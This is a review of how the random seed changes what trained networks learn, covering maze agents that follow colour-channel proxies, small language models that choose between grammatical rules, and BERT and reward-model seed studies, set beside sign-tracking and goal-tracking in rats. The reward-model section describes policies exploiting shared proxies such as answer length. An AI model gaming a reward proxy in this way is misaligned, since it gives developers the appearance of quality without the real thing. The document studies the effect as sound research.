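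Subtracting 50 from the percentage of mazes in which an agent chose the line, then dividing by 30, gives a scale from -1 to +1, like the PavCA index. If the rat boundaries of -0.5 and +0.5 applied, an agent that chose the line in 35 to 65 per cent of mazes would be an intermediate. It would go to the line in some mazes and the gem in others, but unlike an intermediate rat, it couldn't visit both in one trial, because reaching either one ends the episode.

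### Red, green and blue lines

The first test repeated the original choice between a red line and a yellow gem. Most of the 100 agents strongly preferred the gem and found their way quickly, but several equally quick agents had no preference. A researcher who trained only a handful of agents could easily have missed these. If nine in ten agents preferred the gem, for example, there would be a 59 per cent chance that all five agents in a group of five did.

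Ramanauskas and Şimşek then replaced the red line with a green one and tested the same agents. Many now preferred the line, while others still preferred the gem, and both groups included fully capable agents. When the line was blue, all the agents preferred the gem, but some took much longer to reach either object.

So agents that looked nearly alike on one probe divided on another. A general preference for colour over shape can't explain the change, because a green line is no more yellow than a red one. The likely explanation lies in how a computer stores colour. The agent receives each image as three separate grids of numbers, or channels, which give the brightness of red, green and blue at each point. Yellow is red plus green. Against a black background, the objects look like this:

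| Object | Red channel | Green channel | Blue channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow line (the training goal) | bright | bright | dark |
| Yellow gem | bright | bright | dark |
| Red line | bright | dark | dark |
| Green line | dark | bright | dark |
| Blue line | dark | dark | bright |

An agent can find the yellow line in training by using the red channel, the green channel or both, and it earns the same reward whichever it uses. If it relies on the green channel and must choose between a red line and a yellow gem, it can see only the gem. If the line is green, it can see both objects, and the line looks exactly as the training goal did in that channel. An agent that relies on the red channel instead goes to the gem when the line is green, and can see both objects when the line is red.

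Shape must still play some part in this explanation. A green line and a yellow gem are equally bright in the green channel, so an agent that prefers the line must be responding to its shape, or to something that goes with shape, such as size. The choice of channel can explain why agents differ even if they also learned other things about the goal.

### Black backgrounds

If the channel explanation is right, red and green lines should divide the agents in similar ways, but they did not in the first tests. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suspected that the difference came from the mazes' patterned backgrounds, which are brighter in some channels than in others. When they trained 100 new agents on plain black backgrounds, the results for red and green lines were much more alike. Grey backgrounds also removed the difference, although more agents had trouble finding their way.

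The black-background agents also had to choose between a red line and a green line. They split roughly evenly, and many had no strong preference, as one would expect if they had learned to use both channels. Agents that preferred the red line were somewhat less capable than those that preferred the green one. The researchers suggest that the colours of the maze walls or the mouse might explain this.

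If an agent's colour channel governs its choices, its preference between the red and green lines should predict its choice between a red line and a yellow gem. Agents that favour the green line should go for the gem, because the gem is bright in the green channel and the red line is not. A regression across the 100 agents supported this, with the first preference accounting for just over half of the variation in the second (R² = 0.56). Ramanauskas and Şimşek had expected a closer fit, and some agents did not fit the pattern at all. One preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, which suggests that it had learned about shape and also favoured green.

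Another of their results is harder to reconcile with the channel explanation. They trained 100 agents to reach a red line on a black background, where only the red channel shows the goal. With no choice of channel, the agents should have had no reason to diverge. But when tested with a yellow line and a red gem, they again split roughly evenly between the two, and the researchers couldn't explain why. The agents may have differed in how they responded to the unfamiliar brightness in the green channel, or in whether they actually prioritised colour or shape. The experiment doesn't distinguish these possibilities, but channel choice is probably only one source of the differences between runs.

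### One agent in 512

To look for rarer behaviour, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line on a black background. White is bright in all three colour channels, which gives an agent more ways to learn the task. They tested every agent on 11 pairs of objects, with 1,000 mazes for each pair, and searched the results for outliers.

Only one of the 512 agents strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. Two others did not prefer the original white line to a yellow one, as if they ignored the blue channel. Another had no colour preference on any test and did well on all of them. One agent did worse than random movement when both lines were bright in only one channel, which is more a failure of competence than an unusual preference.

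The researchers took 22 measurements of each of 512 agents, so a search for oddities was bound to find some. One agent, for instance, seemed to prefer cyan to yellow, yellow to purple and purple to cyan. Its preferences were all between 45 and 50 per cent, and the researchers attributed this cycle to chance. Chance could not plausibly explain the agent that strongly preferred the white gem, because that preference held over 1,000 mazes.

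The frequency of such agents is much less certain, because one case in 512 is compatible with a true rate between about one in 90 and one in 20,000. An experimenter who trained only ten seeds would probably not see such an agent and would have no reason to suspect that one could exist.

### Types, retests and other probes

Many agents had only a weak preference between red and green lines, which counts against dividing them into two types. If each run had settled on either the red or the green channel, most agents should have fallen into one group near 20 per cent and another near 80 per cent. The many agents in between fit a continuum in which runs use the two channels in different proportions. Ramanauskas and Şimşek show the agents on a scatter plot but don't report a formal test for two clusters, so the spread could still contain two loose groups.

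Even a single agent can produce two clear groups of results. In *Let's Play Again*, Clary, Foley and colleagues (2019) trained agents on five Atari games with three learning methods and ten seeds for each combination, then had every trained agent play 100 games. With one of the methods, a single agent's scores on Q*bert had two peaks, so the same network sometimes did well and sometimes badly. The average score, about 2,425, was among the least common results. Scores on Space Invaders had two peaks only when Clary and colleagues pooled all the seeds, which suggests that the agents themselves differed.

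These scores measure how well an agent played, not what it was pursuing, but the same ambiguity affects preferences. An agent that chooses the line in half its mazes might be indifferent in every maze, or it might reliably choose the line in some layouts and the gem in others. Testing each agent several times on each layout would distinguish these two possibilities.

*Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) reports 50 seeds of one learning method on a simulated gene-therapy task. Some runs formed a dense cluster with low reward, while the rest were spread widely above it, a pattern that fits neither two types nor a single continuum. The runs in the cluster rarely completed the required sequence of steps, so they are better described as failures than as a type with its own preference. A study of proxies therefore has to measure competence separately,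 as Ramanauskas and Şimşek did.

Their agents' preferences should change little on a retest. When a preference is measured over 1,000 mazes, its standard error from chance alone is at most 1.6 percentage points. Two agents that differ by 20 points would therefore almost certainly differ in the same direction on another thousand mazes of the same kind. By this measure, the differences between maze agents are far more stable than the small differences in ordinary accuracy between Jordan's image classifiers, which mostly disappeared on new images.

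Preferences also carried over from one pair of objects to another, with a correlation of 0.75, much higher than any that D'Amour and colleagues found between HANS and other language tests. But both maze probes included a red line and depended on which colour channel an agent used, so the result fits the pattern in the classifiers. There is no evidence here that an agent relying on colour in a maze would also prefer, say, a fixed location to a movable object.

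A single agent can contain two different proxies. Langosco and colleagues' agents, like those of Ramanauskas and Şimşek, had two parts: an actor that chooses moves and a critic that estimates future reward. In the coin game from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the critic's estimates were highest when the agent was touching the wall at the end of the level, and the coin's presence made no discernible difference. The team then made the wall passable. If the actor had been following the critic's estimates, it should have stayed at the wall, but it kept moving right, through the wall, all 114 times it got there. An agent's route therefore shows which proxy governs its movements, and this may differ from the proxy that its reward estimates track.

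### Genes, environment and the seed

In the maze experiments, the seed set both the network's starting weights and the mazes it met in training. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that these "could loosely represent the genes and the environment", which interact to produce the outcome. Both the weights and the mazes changed every time, so the experiments cannot show how much each contributed to an agent's preference.

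An experimenter could separate the effects of starting weights and mazes without increasing the number of agents. Combining each of ten sets of starting weights with the same ten sequences of mazes would make 100 agents. The more similar the preferences of agents with the same starting weights, the more of the variation the weights would explain. Similarity among agents trained on the same mazes would show how much the mazes explain. Some variation could also depend on the particular combination of weights and mazes, and Jordan's results for starting weights and data order suggest that the two effects might not simply add together.

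In reinforcement learning, unlike training on a fixed set of photographs, an agent's moves determine what it encounters next. Two agents in the same maze will gather different experience as soon as one turns left and the other turns right, so giving them the same sequence of mazes isn't equivalent to giving them the same upbringing. Starting weights are also only a loose equivalent of genes, because they are drawn at random rather than inherited from parents that had already coped with mazes.

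### Corner-seeking as a stage

Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained each agent for 10 million steps, long enough for its performance to settle, and then tested it. They don't report how preferences changed during training. A newer experiment followed agents throughout, using a simplified version of the cheese-in-the-corner maze.

In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) removed the maze's inner walls and varied two settings, α and γ. α is the fraction of training episodes in which the cheese could be anywhere; in the rest, it was in the corner. γ is the discount rate, which makes the reward smaller the longer the agent takes to reach the cheese. If γ is 0.98, cheese reached on the tenth move is worth γ⁹, or about 0.83. The team trained 14 or 15 agents with different seeds for each of 12 combinations of these settings,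 then compared the agents' move probabilities with those of several simple strategies. The study is one of the few recent seed sweeps to classify agents' behavior as well as their scores.

Agents typically began by moving up or left at random, regardless of where the cheese was. Many then took a direct route to the corner, collecting the cheese if it lay on the way, and later went straight to the cheese. With α = 0.6 and a discount rate (γ) of 0.98, 23 of 25 agents passed through all three stages. Elliott and colleagues chose that combination because it produced the full sequence most often. With α = 0.7 and the same discount rate, some agents skipped the corner-seeking stage and others didn't, though they differed only in their seed. Occasionally, an agent headed correctly for the cheese when it lay on one side but not the other.

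Agents that appear to be different types could therefore differ only in when they change. If a researcher stopped every run at the same step, some agents might be corner-seekers and others cheese-seekers, even though most of the corner-seekers would have changed with more training. The settings affected when the corner-seeking stage began far more than the seed did. A formula using only α and γ predicted its start to within about 9 per cent.

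Further training changed these agents because the cheese was often away from the corner, so agents that went to the corner earned less reward. In the colour mazes, the training goal was always a yellow line, which agents could find using either colour channel, so training did not correct a preference for one channel. Differences of this kind could persist however long training continued, although nobody has shown that they do.

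The share of training levels that must separate the goal from the proxy depends on the task. Abdel Sadek and colleagues found that ordinary training kept producing corner-seeking agents until the cheese was away from the corner in about 10 per cent of levels. When the proxy was a dish, about 1 per cent was enough, and much longer training lowered that threshold slightly. In the coin game, moving the coin in 2 per cent of levels greatly reduced reliance on the proxy. The paper reports averages over seeds, so a middling result could mean either that half the runs always followed the proxy or that every run followed it half the time. Comparing the agents with rats requires knowing which happened.

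### Beyond coloured lines

The colour mazes show that changing the seed can alter what a capable agent pursues. They can't show how often this happens elsewhere, since even in these mazes the proportion of agents choosing the line changed with its colour and the background. Photographs rarely contain objects that are bright in exactly one or two colour channels, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek acknowledge that their small mazes may not have been varied enough for agents to learn a meaningful general rule. The original preference for colour isn't universal, since Brown and Young (2026) found in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* that shape mattered more in their mazes, where they trained each agent with a single seed.

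Agents in more complex games also rely on unintended cues. In the tennis game Pong, the opponent's paddle follows the ball, and agents learn to infer the ball's position from the paddle's. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, tested agents on altered versions of Atari games, including one in which the opponent stops moving after returning the ball. Most changes were meant to make the games no harder for people, but the agents' scores fell sharply. The results combine three trained copies of each agent, so they show that shortcuts are common but not whether copies of the same agent learn different ones.

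*Functional Graphs for Predicting and Explaining Goal Failure in Sparse Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026) also compares seeds, but it measures the agents' ability rather than the proxies they learned. Agents with similar training records reached between 26 and 67 per cent of their goals when tested. Those that reached fewer goals were less capable, and nothing suggests that they were pursuing something else.

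A robotics experiment resembles the colour mazes more closely. *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes simulated robots that learned to insert a peg into a hole. With some seeds, the robot learned to turn the peg by dropping it above the hole and catching it. This worked in simulation but depended on precise timing and tended to fail on a real robot. Every run had the same goal and only the method differed, but as with the yellow line, training rewarded a solution that stopped working when conditions changed. To address this, the researchers trained several copies, added random errors to their movements and kept the copy that performed best with these errors.

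Larger agents can learn misleading cues too. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) found that agents that can call software tools while answering questions learned to choose a tool because of superficial features of the prompt. The experiment varied the strength of the cue, and the effect largely disappeared when the feature matched the task less than about 80 per cent of the time. To find out whether agents also learn different cues from run to run, researchers would have to repeat the training with many seeds, and each run would take much longer than 40 minutes.

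## Repeated training of language models and reward models

Each of Ramanauskas and Şimşek's maze agents took 40 minutes to train. Training a large language model can take months and cost many millions of dollars, so hardly anyone repeats it just to test a different seed. Most of the evidence on systems larger than the maze agents comes from small language models, from bigger ones that researchers partly reset and retrained, and from a few released sets of repeated runs.

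### Runs that succeed and runs that fail

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small language models to add numbers. The training numbers had up to 35 digits, written in reverse order with hints marking each digit's position, and the test numbers had 40. A model should add the longer numbers correctly if it has learned a general procedure for addition, but not if it relies on something peculiar to the training lengths. The team trained models from 200 random seeds at each of a range of sizes, and at many sizes the scores fell into a high group and a low group.

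Variation between seeds could explain some of the sudden jumps in ability that researchers have reported as language models grow. Suppose that failed training runs score 5 per cent, successful runs score 90 per cent, and a larger model raises the chance of success from 40 to 60 per cent. The average score rises only from 39 to 56 per cent, but the most common score jumps from 5 to 90 per cent. A researcher who trains one model of each size has a 36 per cent chance of seeing that jump and a 16 per cent chance of seeing the score drop from 90 to 5 per cent.

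The addition models behaved similarly. As they grew, the share of runs scoring above 20 per cent and the average score of those runs mostly rose gradually, while the most common score jumped. Successful runs did appear abruptly when the models went from two layers to three, which Zhao and colleagues interpret as the minimum capacity for the task.

The scoring might have created the two groups, since one wrong digit makes a whole answer wrong. The team therefore also measured the loss on the worst digit in each answer, which changes smoothly as a model improves, and still found the two groups.

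### Two rules for forming a question

Models that succeed at addition differ in competence from those that fail. Another experiment by Zhao and colleagues is closer to sign-tracking and goal-tracking, because two rules work equally well in training.

The model has to turn a statement into a question by moving a verb such as "does" to the front. It could move the first such verb in the sentence, or the one that belongs to the main clause. For "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait", both rules give the same question. For "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", the first-verb rule gives "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?", which is ungrammatical. Every question in the training data fitted both rules. The team also trained the models to copy statements, and varied how many of these had a clause in the middle, since such sentences encourage the main-clause rule.

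With 80 seeds in each condition, some models scored close to zero on the probe, meaning they almost always applied the first-verb rule, and others scored close to 100 per cent. When a tenth of the copied statements had a clause in the middle, seeds scored either 0 or 80–100 per cent. Some seeds learned the first-verb rule even when all the copied statements had such a clause.

Larger models divided more cleanly between the two rules. With the mixture fixed at 90 per cent, three-layer models clustered around a score of 70 per cent and applied neither rule consistently. Most six-layer models scored 100 per cent and some scored 0, and a statistical test rejected the hypothesis that their scores had a single peak. This is much stronger evidence for distinct types than the BERT basins or the colour mazes, though it comes from an artificial grammar with only two candidate rules.

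To test larger models without training them from scratch, Zhao and colleagues took Qwen2.5-0.5B, which has about half a billion weights, and reset its final attention layer and output layer to random values. They then retrained the whole model on news text mixed with multiple-choice questions, using 80 random seeds for each mixture. When questions made up 10 per cent of the mixture, one group of runs scored near zero and another scored 25 per cent or more. Guessing among the four options would score 25 per cent on average, so the groups differed mainly in whether the model had learned to answer in the required format. A model three times as large reliably scored at or above chance on the same mixture, but its runs also split into groups when questions made up a smaller share.

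### Released sets of repeated runs

In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) released 25 BERT models, each pretrained from scratch with different starting weights and data order. They trained five small classifiers on top of each model to identify whom a pronoun refers to, then measured how closely each classifier's gender bias across 60 occupations followed the real share of women in those occupations.

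Accuracy barely varied, at 62.6 ± 1.2 per cent, but the correlation with employment figures ranged from 0.1 to 0.7. The averages for the 25 copies had a standard deviation of 0.11, compared with about 0.05 expected if the pretraining seed made no difference. Sellam and colleagues then retested five of the copies with 25 new classifiers each. The results for four of them moved closer together, so some of the earlier differences had been noise. The fifth remained clearly different, with a correlation of 0.57, against 0.37 for the copy they compared it with (p = 0.009).

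Those standard deviations imply that the pretraining seed accounts for at least roughly two-thirds of the variance. On the stereotype probes of D'Amour and colleagues, it accounted for less than a third. Much of this difference probably arises because Sellam and colleagues kept BERT's weights fixed while they trained the classifiers, so the second stage could add little variation.

After 50,000 more training steps on text with many of the gendered pronouns swapped, the average correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.26, and the range narrowed to between 0.0 and 0.4.

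The pretraining seed also affected the word-overlap shortcut, this time when fine-tuning could change BERT's weights. Two networks fine-tuned from the same pretrained copy of BERT agreed on 88 per cent of the HANS pairs where shared words mislead, and two from different copies agreed on 82 per cent. On ordinary test examples, the figures were 94 and 90 per cent.

BERT fills in missing words, whereas today's chatbots developed from models that predict the next word. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) provides 50 training runs of next-word models, with ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million weights. Average accuracy at each size was similar across seeds, except in two runs at the largest size. Those two had sudden spikes in their training loss, so they look like partly failed runs and are weak evidence about preferences.

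The runs agreed less on individual questions. Cohen's κ, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for identical answers, was about 0.5. On four-option questions with answers spread evenly, two runs with that κ would choose the same option about 62 per cent of the time. Independent mistakes could account for much of the disagreement, as with Jordan's image classifiers. Scores for gender bias also varied widely, but van der Wal and colleagues suspect the benchmarks are unreliable. This objection is fair for any bias score measured only once, which is why the retest of the five BERTs matters.

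*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) measures how much the next-word predictions of the same set of models differed between runs during training. The runs first became more alike, as they all learned how common each word is. Between about step 256 and step 2,000 they diverged sharply, because each began to use context in its own way, even though every run was getting better at prediction. They then slowly converged again, although larger models did so faster and the smallest barely converged. Predictions for rare words ended up further apart than they had been before training.

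Larger models seem to differ less from one another on ordinary text, where there is plenty of data to determine what they learn. They may still disagree where the data fit more than one rule. The six-layer models trained to form questions disagreed more completely than the three-layer ones.

### Reward models

Developers often adjust a language model with the help of a second network, the reward model, which learns to score answers from pairs that people have compared. If answers A and B get scores r_A and r_B, the predicted probability that people prefer A is

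1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)),

so a lead of one point means a 73 per cent chance. The developer then trains the language model, called the policy, to write answers that score highly. If the reward model has picked up a proxy for quality, such as length, the policy will tend to find it. Optimisation therefore works as a probe, and one that nobody has to design.

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) varied pretraining and fine-tuning separately. They pretrained five models with different seeds and fine-tuned each one five times, which gave 25 reward models for each of three tasks at each of three sizes, up to 3 billion weights. Within each set of 25, accuracy on held-out comparisons was nearly equal. For summaries of Reddit posts, the largest models averaged 71.4 per cent, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points.

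The simplest way to optimise against a reward model is to generate several answers and keep the one it scores highest. Pairs of the largest models picked the same summary this often:

| Summaries to choose from | Same pretraining seed | Different pretraining seeds | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 86% | 78% | 50% |
| 16 | 57% | 40% | 6% |
| 64 | 43% | 26% | 2% |

The reward models' disagreement over 64 summaries seems to matter, since even the best few apparently differed noticeably in quality. Choosing the best of 64 raised the average score from 0.67 to 2.88 on the reward model that made the choice. Reward models with the same pretraining seed gave the chosen summaries an average of 2.63, and those with other pretraining seeds gave them 2.35. About a quarter of the apparent improvement was therefore specific to one pretraining run and its fine-tuning. The gap did not close in larger models.

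As the policy was trained by reinforcement learning, the reward models agreed less on how to rank its summaries. The usual training objective is the average reward minus λ times a measure of how far the policy has moved from its starting point. Agreement fell most when λ was small, which let the policy move further. Reward models with different pretraining seeds again agreed less than those that shared one.

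Eisenstein and colleagues also averaged the scores of five reward models and used the average to pick the best of 64 summaries. When the five models had different pretraining seeds, the chosen summary beat the original policy's 90 per cent of the time, as judged by a larger reward model. The figure was 87 per cent when only the fine-tuning seeds differed and 85 per cent with a single reward model.

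Averaging did not remove proxies that all the seeds had learned. Whichever reward model the team used, policies trained for summary quality wrote summaries about twice as long, and those trained for factual accuracy wrote shorter ones with fewer numbers. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) explains this mathematically. Independent errors cancel in an average, but a shared bias remains, and the policy converges on it. The use of lists seems to have depended partly on the seed. With three of five reward models, about half of the policy's helpful-assistant answers came to contain lists, compared with 8 per cent of the answers in the original data.

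### Fine-tuning from different starting points

The pretraining seed can also determine what a model will learn later. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, pretrained 278 small language models on statements about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. The models saw the cities only as code numbers, so they had to infer the map from these statements. Yang and Park then fine-tuned each model to give the angle between two lines joining pairs of cities. The four cities in each fine-tuning example were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere, while the probe mixed the two regions.

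The models' final pretraining losses were within 5 per cent of one another, yet their accuracy on the probe ranged from 7 to 50 per cent. Of the 278 models, 216 stayed within the range that counts as failure, and only 15 reached 30 per cent. This looks more like a common outcome with a few exceptions than like two types. The fine-tuning seed mattered much less. When Yang and Park fine-tuned seven of the models 14 times each, only those near the borderline varied much.

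They also combined the starting weights of ten runs with the data orders of all ten, a crossed experiment that nobody has yet run on the maze agents. A run's original score did not predict how well its starting weights would do with other data orders, or how well its data order would do with other starting weights. Success depended on the particular combination rather than on either one alone.

The successful runs had better internal representations. Yang and Park trained two poor models to match a good one's internal activity, continued this matching during fine-tuning, and raised their scores to 28 and 27 per cent. Training them to match the good model's outputs instead left them at about 7 per cent. Before fine-tuning, the good and poor models agreed on most next-word predictions, so their behaviour revealed little of this difference.

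Released language models vary in the same way. Yang and Park taught the ten 160-million-parameter PolyPythias runs which city each invented person lived in and which country each city was in, then asked which country each person lived in. Accuracy ranged from 21 to 32 per cent across these runs, and from 30 to 54 per cent across the 410-million-parameter runs.

In fine-tuning experiments on safety, the seed has changed the size of an effect more than its direction. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports five seeds for each combination of model and dataset. Fine-tuning made the models substantially more harmful in every case. In the most extreme case, a Llama model with a billion weights scored 0.73 or 0.82 for harmfulness depending on the seed. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) tests for human-like cognitive biases with three seeds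 and notes that comparisons across seeds are rare because of their cost. Samples this small could easily miss a minority type, just as a handful of maze agents could.

### Models with no siblings

Very few repeated pretraining runs are available to study for models with more than a few billion weights. One team trained ten copies of Llama-2-7B, a 7-billion-weight model, but van der Wal and colleagues note that these are still not public. Developers normally pretrain a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, only once. They may fine-tune it many times, but the resulting versions all share a pretraining seed, and the reward models that shared a pretraining seed agreed most with each other. Comparing such versions would therefore probably understate how much pretraining again with a new seed could change. Users and outside testers typically get only one version, so they can measure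 its preferences in detail but can't tell whether another seed would have produced the same ones.

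## How large, stable and distinct the differences are in rats

Training many rats is far easier than training many large language models. Between 2004 and 2010, six members of one laboratory at the University of Michigan trained male rats for five days with almost identical procedures that paired a lever with a food pellet. Meyer and colleagues pooled the results for 1,878 of them. With cutoffs at -0.5 and +0.5 on the PavCA index, 657 rats (35 per cent) were sign-trackers, 571 (30 per cent) were goal-trackers and 650 (35 per cent) were intermediates.

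None of these classes is rare. Ten rats picked at random from that pool would include at least one goal-tracker about 97 per cent of the time. By contrast, only one maze agent in 512 strongly preferred the white gem.

### Two peaks

On the first day most rats favoured the cup, probably because they had spent a day or two collecting pellets from it. By the fourth and fifth days the scores had two peaks, one on each side of zero, with many rats in between. Lever contacts and cup entries also became more negatively correlated across rats, going from -0.18 on the first day to -0.58 on the fifth. By then sign-trackers and goal-trackers made only their favoured response on more than 80 per cent of trials, on average, while intermediates made both responses on about half of theirs.

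*Incentive salience attribution, "sensation-seeking" and "novelty-seeking" are independent traits* reports that the averages of the three classes had separated by the second session in another large sample. But researchers assign the classes from the final scores, so the early separation of the averages doesn't show that a second-session score would sort individual rats correctly. The language models that Fehlauer and colleagues followed also diverged early in training, but most later grew more alike again, whereas the rats did not within five sessions.

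The two peaks are weaker evidence for two types of rat than they look, because the index itself helps to produce them. Two of its three parts reach their limit once a rat responds on every trial and stops making one of the responses. A rat that touches the lever once per trial and never visits the cup gets the same response bias, +1, as a rat that touches it ten times. Rats with different habits therefore cluster at the ends of the scale. A rat also can't have its head in the cup while it gnaws the lever, so a mild preference for one could easily lead it to neglect the other almost completely.

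One way to check whether the index creates the groups is to look at the raw measurements instead. Zhao and colleagues did something similar with their addition models, replacing all-or-nothing marking with a smoother measure, and still found two groups. Godin and Huppé-Gourgues plotted lever presses, cup entries and response times for 189 rats and saw no definite clusters. They judged this by eye, so they could have missed a loose division, but a sharp one should have been visible.

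Some samples don't have two peaks in the index. The scores of the 48 rats in *Sign Tracking, but Not Goal Tracking, is Resistant to Outcome Devaluation* formed one broad spread that leaned towards goal-tracking. Every rat visited the cup, and none came close to pure sign-tracking, although they had at least seven training sessions instead of the usual five. These rats were a different strain from the Michigan rats, were on a restricted diet and received drops of sucrose instead of pellets. The experiment can't show which of these differences mattered.

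The evidence from networks is also mixed. Most of the six-layer models that learned to form questions applied one rule or the other almost without exception, but many of the maze agents choosing between red and green lines had only a weak preference. In both rats and networks, whether individuals seem to fall into distinct types depends partly on the task and partly on how researchers score it.

### What the cut-offs do

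The 48 sucrose-trained rats had no natural dividing line, so the researchers split them at the median, -0.466, and counted every rat above it as a sign-tracker. A rat that scored -0.45 on all three parts of the index would be counted as a sign-tracker even though it entered the cup more than two and a half times for every lever press. The researchers acknowledge that other laboratories might have called some of these rats intermediates or even goal-trackers.

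Godin and Huppé-Gourgues show how much the choice of boundaries matters by sorting the same 189 rats in three ways. The first uses the conventional boundaries of -0.5 and +0.5. The second fits a smooth curve to the distribution of scores and puts one boundary where the curve falls most steeply from the goal-tracking peak and the other where it rises most steeply towards the sign-tracking peak. The third uses *k*-means, a standard procedure that divides scores into a chosen number of groups so that each score lies close to the centre of its group.

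| Method | Goal-trackers | Intermediates | Sign-trackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed boundaries at ±0.5 | 39 | 85 | 65 |
| Steepest slopes | 40 | 57 | 92 |
| *k*-means with three groups | 50 | 39 | 100 |

More than half of the rats classified as intermediate by the first method fall into another class under the third. In a separate sample of 34 rats, the fixed boundaries classified only two as goal-trackers, while the other two methods classified eight. Fitted boundaries can therefore let a laboratory train fewer animals to get enough goal-trackers. But *k*-means divides any set of scores into three groups if a researcher specifies three, so sorting the rats this way is not evidence that three kinds of rat exist.

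Many experiments then leave out the intermediate rats, which makes the remaining groups look more distinct than they are in the whole population. Suppose rats' scores were spread evenly from -1 to +1, with no distinct types. Splitting them at zero gives two groups whose averages differ by 1.0, about three and a half times the standard deviation within each group. If a researcher discards every rat between -0.5 and +0.5, the averages differ by 1.5 and the standard deviation within each group halves. The averages are now more than ten standard deviations apart, and a graph of the remaining scores would suggest two distinct types.

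Discarding the intermediate rats also strengthens correlations with other measures. With the same evenly spread scores and a linear relationship, a correlation of 0.30 among all the rats would rise to about 0.38 among those that remain. *Individual variation in the attribution of incentive salience to social cues* reports that sign-trackers, but not goal-trackers, sought out unfamiliar rats in an experiment that excluded intermediates and tested fewer than twenty animals. Such a result could be real and still provide little evidence about the third of rats in the middle.

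In network research, Brown and colleagues likewise compared only the ten best and ten worst of the 100 BERTs. This is a sensible way to look for a mechanism, but it can't show whether the other 80 fall into two groups. Juneja and colleagues have stronger evidence for two clusters because they sorted the full set.

### Days, weeks and a lifetime

A rat's preference is very steady from one day to the next. *The Nature of Phenotypic Variation in Pavlovian Conditioning* (Iliescu, Hall and colleagues, 2018) describes two experiments in which rats were trained for 12 days. A rat's lever presses on days 9 and 10 correlated with its lever presses on days 11 and 12 at 0.94 in the first experiment and 0.91 in the second. For cup entries, the correlations were 0.93 and 0.80. These figures are far above the split-half agreement between fully trained image classifiers and closer to what one would expect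 from the maze agents.

The evidence is thinner over longer periods. Meyer and colleagues report that the classes remained distinct in rats trained for up to 22 days and, from unpublished data, that sign-tracking persisted after six weeks without training. The class averages can remain different even if some rats switch classes.

Villaruel and Chaudhri (2016), in *Individual Differences in the Attribution of Incentive Salience*, followed individual rats for longer and found that a good number did change. Their 76 rats saw a lever for ten seconds before a port delivered a small drink of 15 per cent alcohol. Most of the rats had three sessions a week, so the 24 sessions took about eight weeks. The researchers scored each rat's response bias over the first, middle and last eight sessions. By the end, 28 rats were goal-trackers, 16 were intermediates and 32 were sign-trackers, including 13 that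 had been goal-trackers in the first or middle block.

For the first 11 sessions, these 13 rats visited the port about as often as the rats that remained goal-trackers. From session 15, they pressed the lever as often as the rats that had favoured it from the start. An experiment of the usual length would have ended long before this change and probably put many of them in the wrong class, or at least in one they would later leave.

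Villaruel and Chaudhri suggest that repeated exposure to alcohol may have made the lever more attractive, in which case rats given food pellets might not change so late. The shift resembles that of the maze agents that headed for the corner before learning to go to the cheese, but those agents changed because of reward. The rats got their drink whether or not they changed, so something else must have caused their shift.

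This evidence covers only weeks, and rats can live for two years or more. It supports the claim that the preference is stable across daily sessions and, with some exceptions, across a month or two. Testing whether it is stable across life would require retests many months apart, preferably after long breaks, because a rat that repeats the same routine every day may just be keeping up a habit. Trained networks with fixed weights don't raise this problem because they don't age.

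### From the lever to other cues

If sign-tracking reflects a general attraction to cues, a rat that is attracted to the lever should be attracted to other cues too. In the easiest test of this, researchers keep the lever but remove the food cup, and the rat can poke its nose into a hole to make the lever appear for a few seconds without food. A cue that an animal will work for in this way is called a conditioned reinforcer. In two datasets that Meyer and colleagues reanalysed, rats with higher PavCA scores worked harder to see the lever, with correlations of 0.62 and 0.64.

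*Sensitivity to food and cocaine cues are independent traits* (King, Tripi and colleagues, 2021) reports the largest test of carry-over, in 2,716 rats at two universities. The rats came from a stock deliberately mixed from eight inbred strains. The 1,528 rats at Buffalo could poke their noses to bring the lever out. The index accounted for 38 per cent of the variation among males, and 48 per cent among females, in how many times a rat pressed the lever each time it came out. This relationship is strong, but both measures count presses on the same lever. The index predicted much less of the variation in the number of nose pokes.

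The same rats then received four injections of cocaine on a floor of one texture and four of saline on a floor of another. They came to spend more time on the cocaine floor, but their PavCA scores did not predict how much more. At Michigan, 1,188 rats received cocaine in one chamber on five days and were later more active there even without the drug. Their scores did not predict the size of this increase either. With samples this large, a correlation of even 0.1 would very probably have shown up.

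King and colleagues had expected a link because, in an earlier experiment with a different strain, sign-trackers came to prefer a cocaine-paired floor and goal-trackers did not. The new result is more convincing for this stock of rats because the sample is large and includes the intermediates, but it doesn't cover every drug cue. A rat can't seize a floor as it would a lever, and earlier research reviewed by Meyer and colleagues found that sign-trackers responded more strongly to small, distinct cocaine cues.

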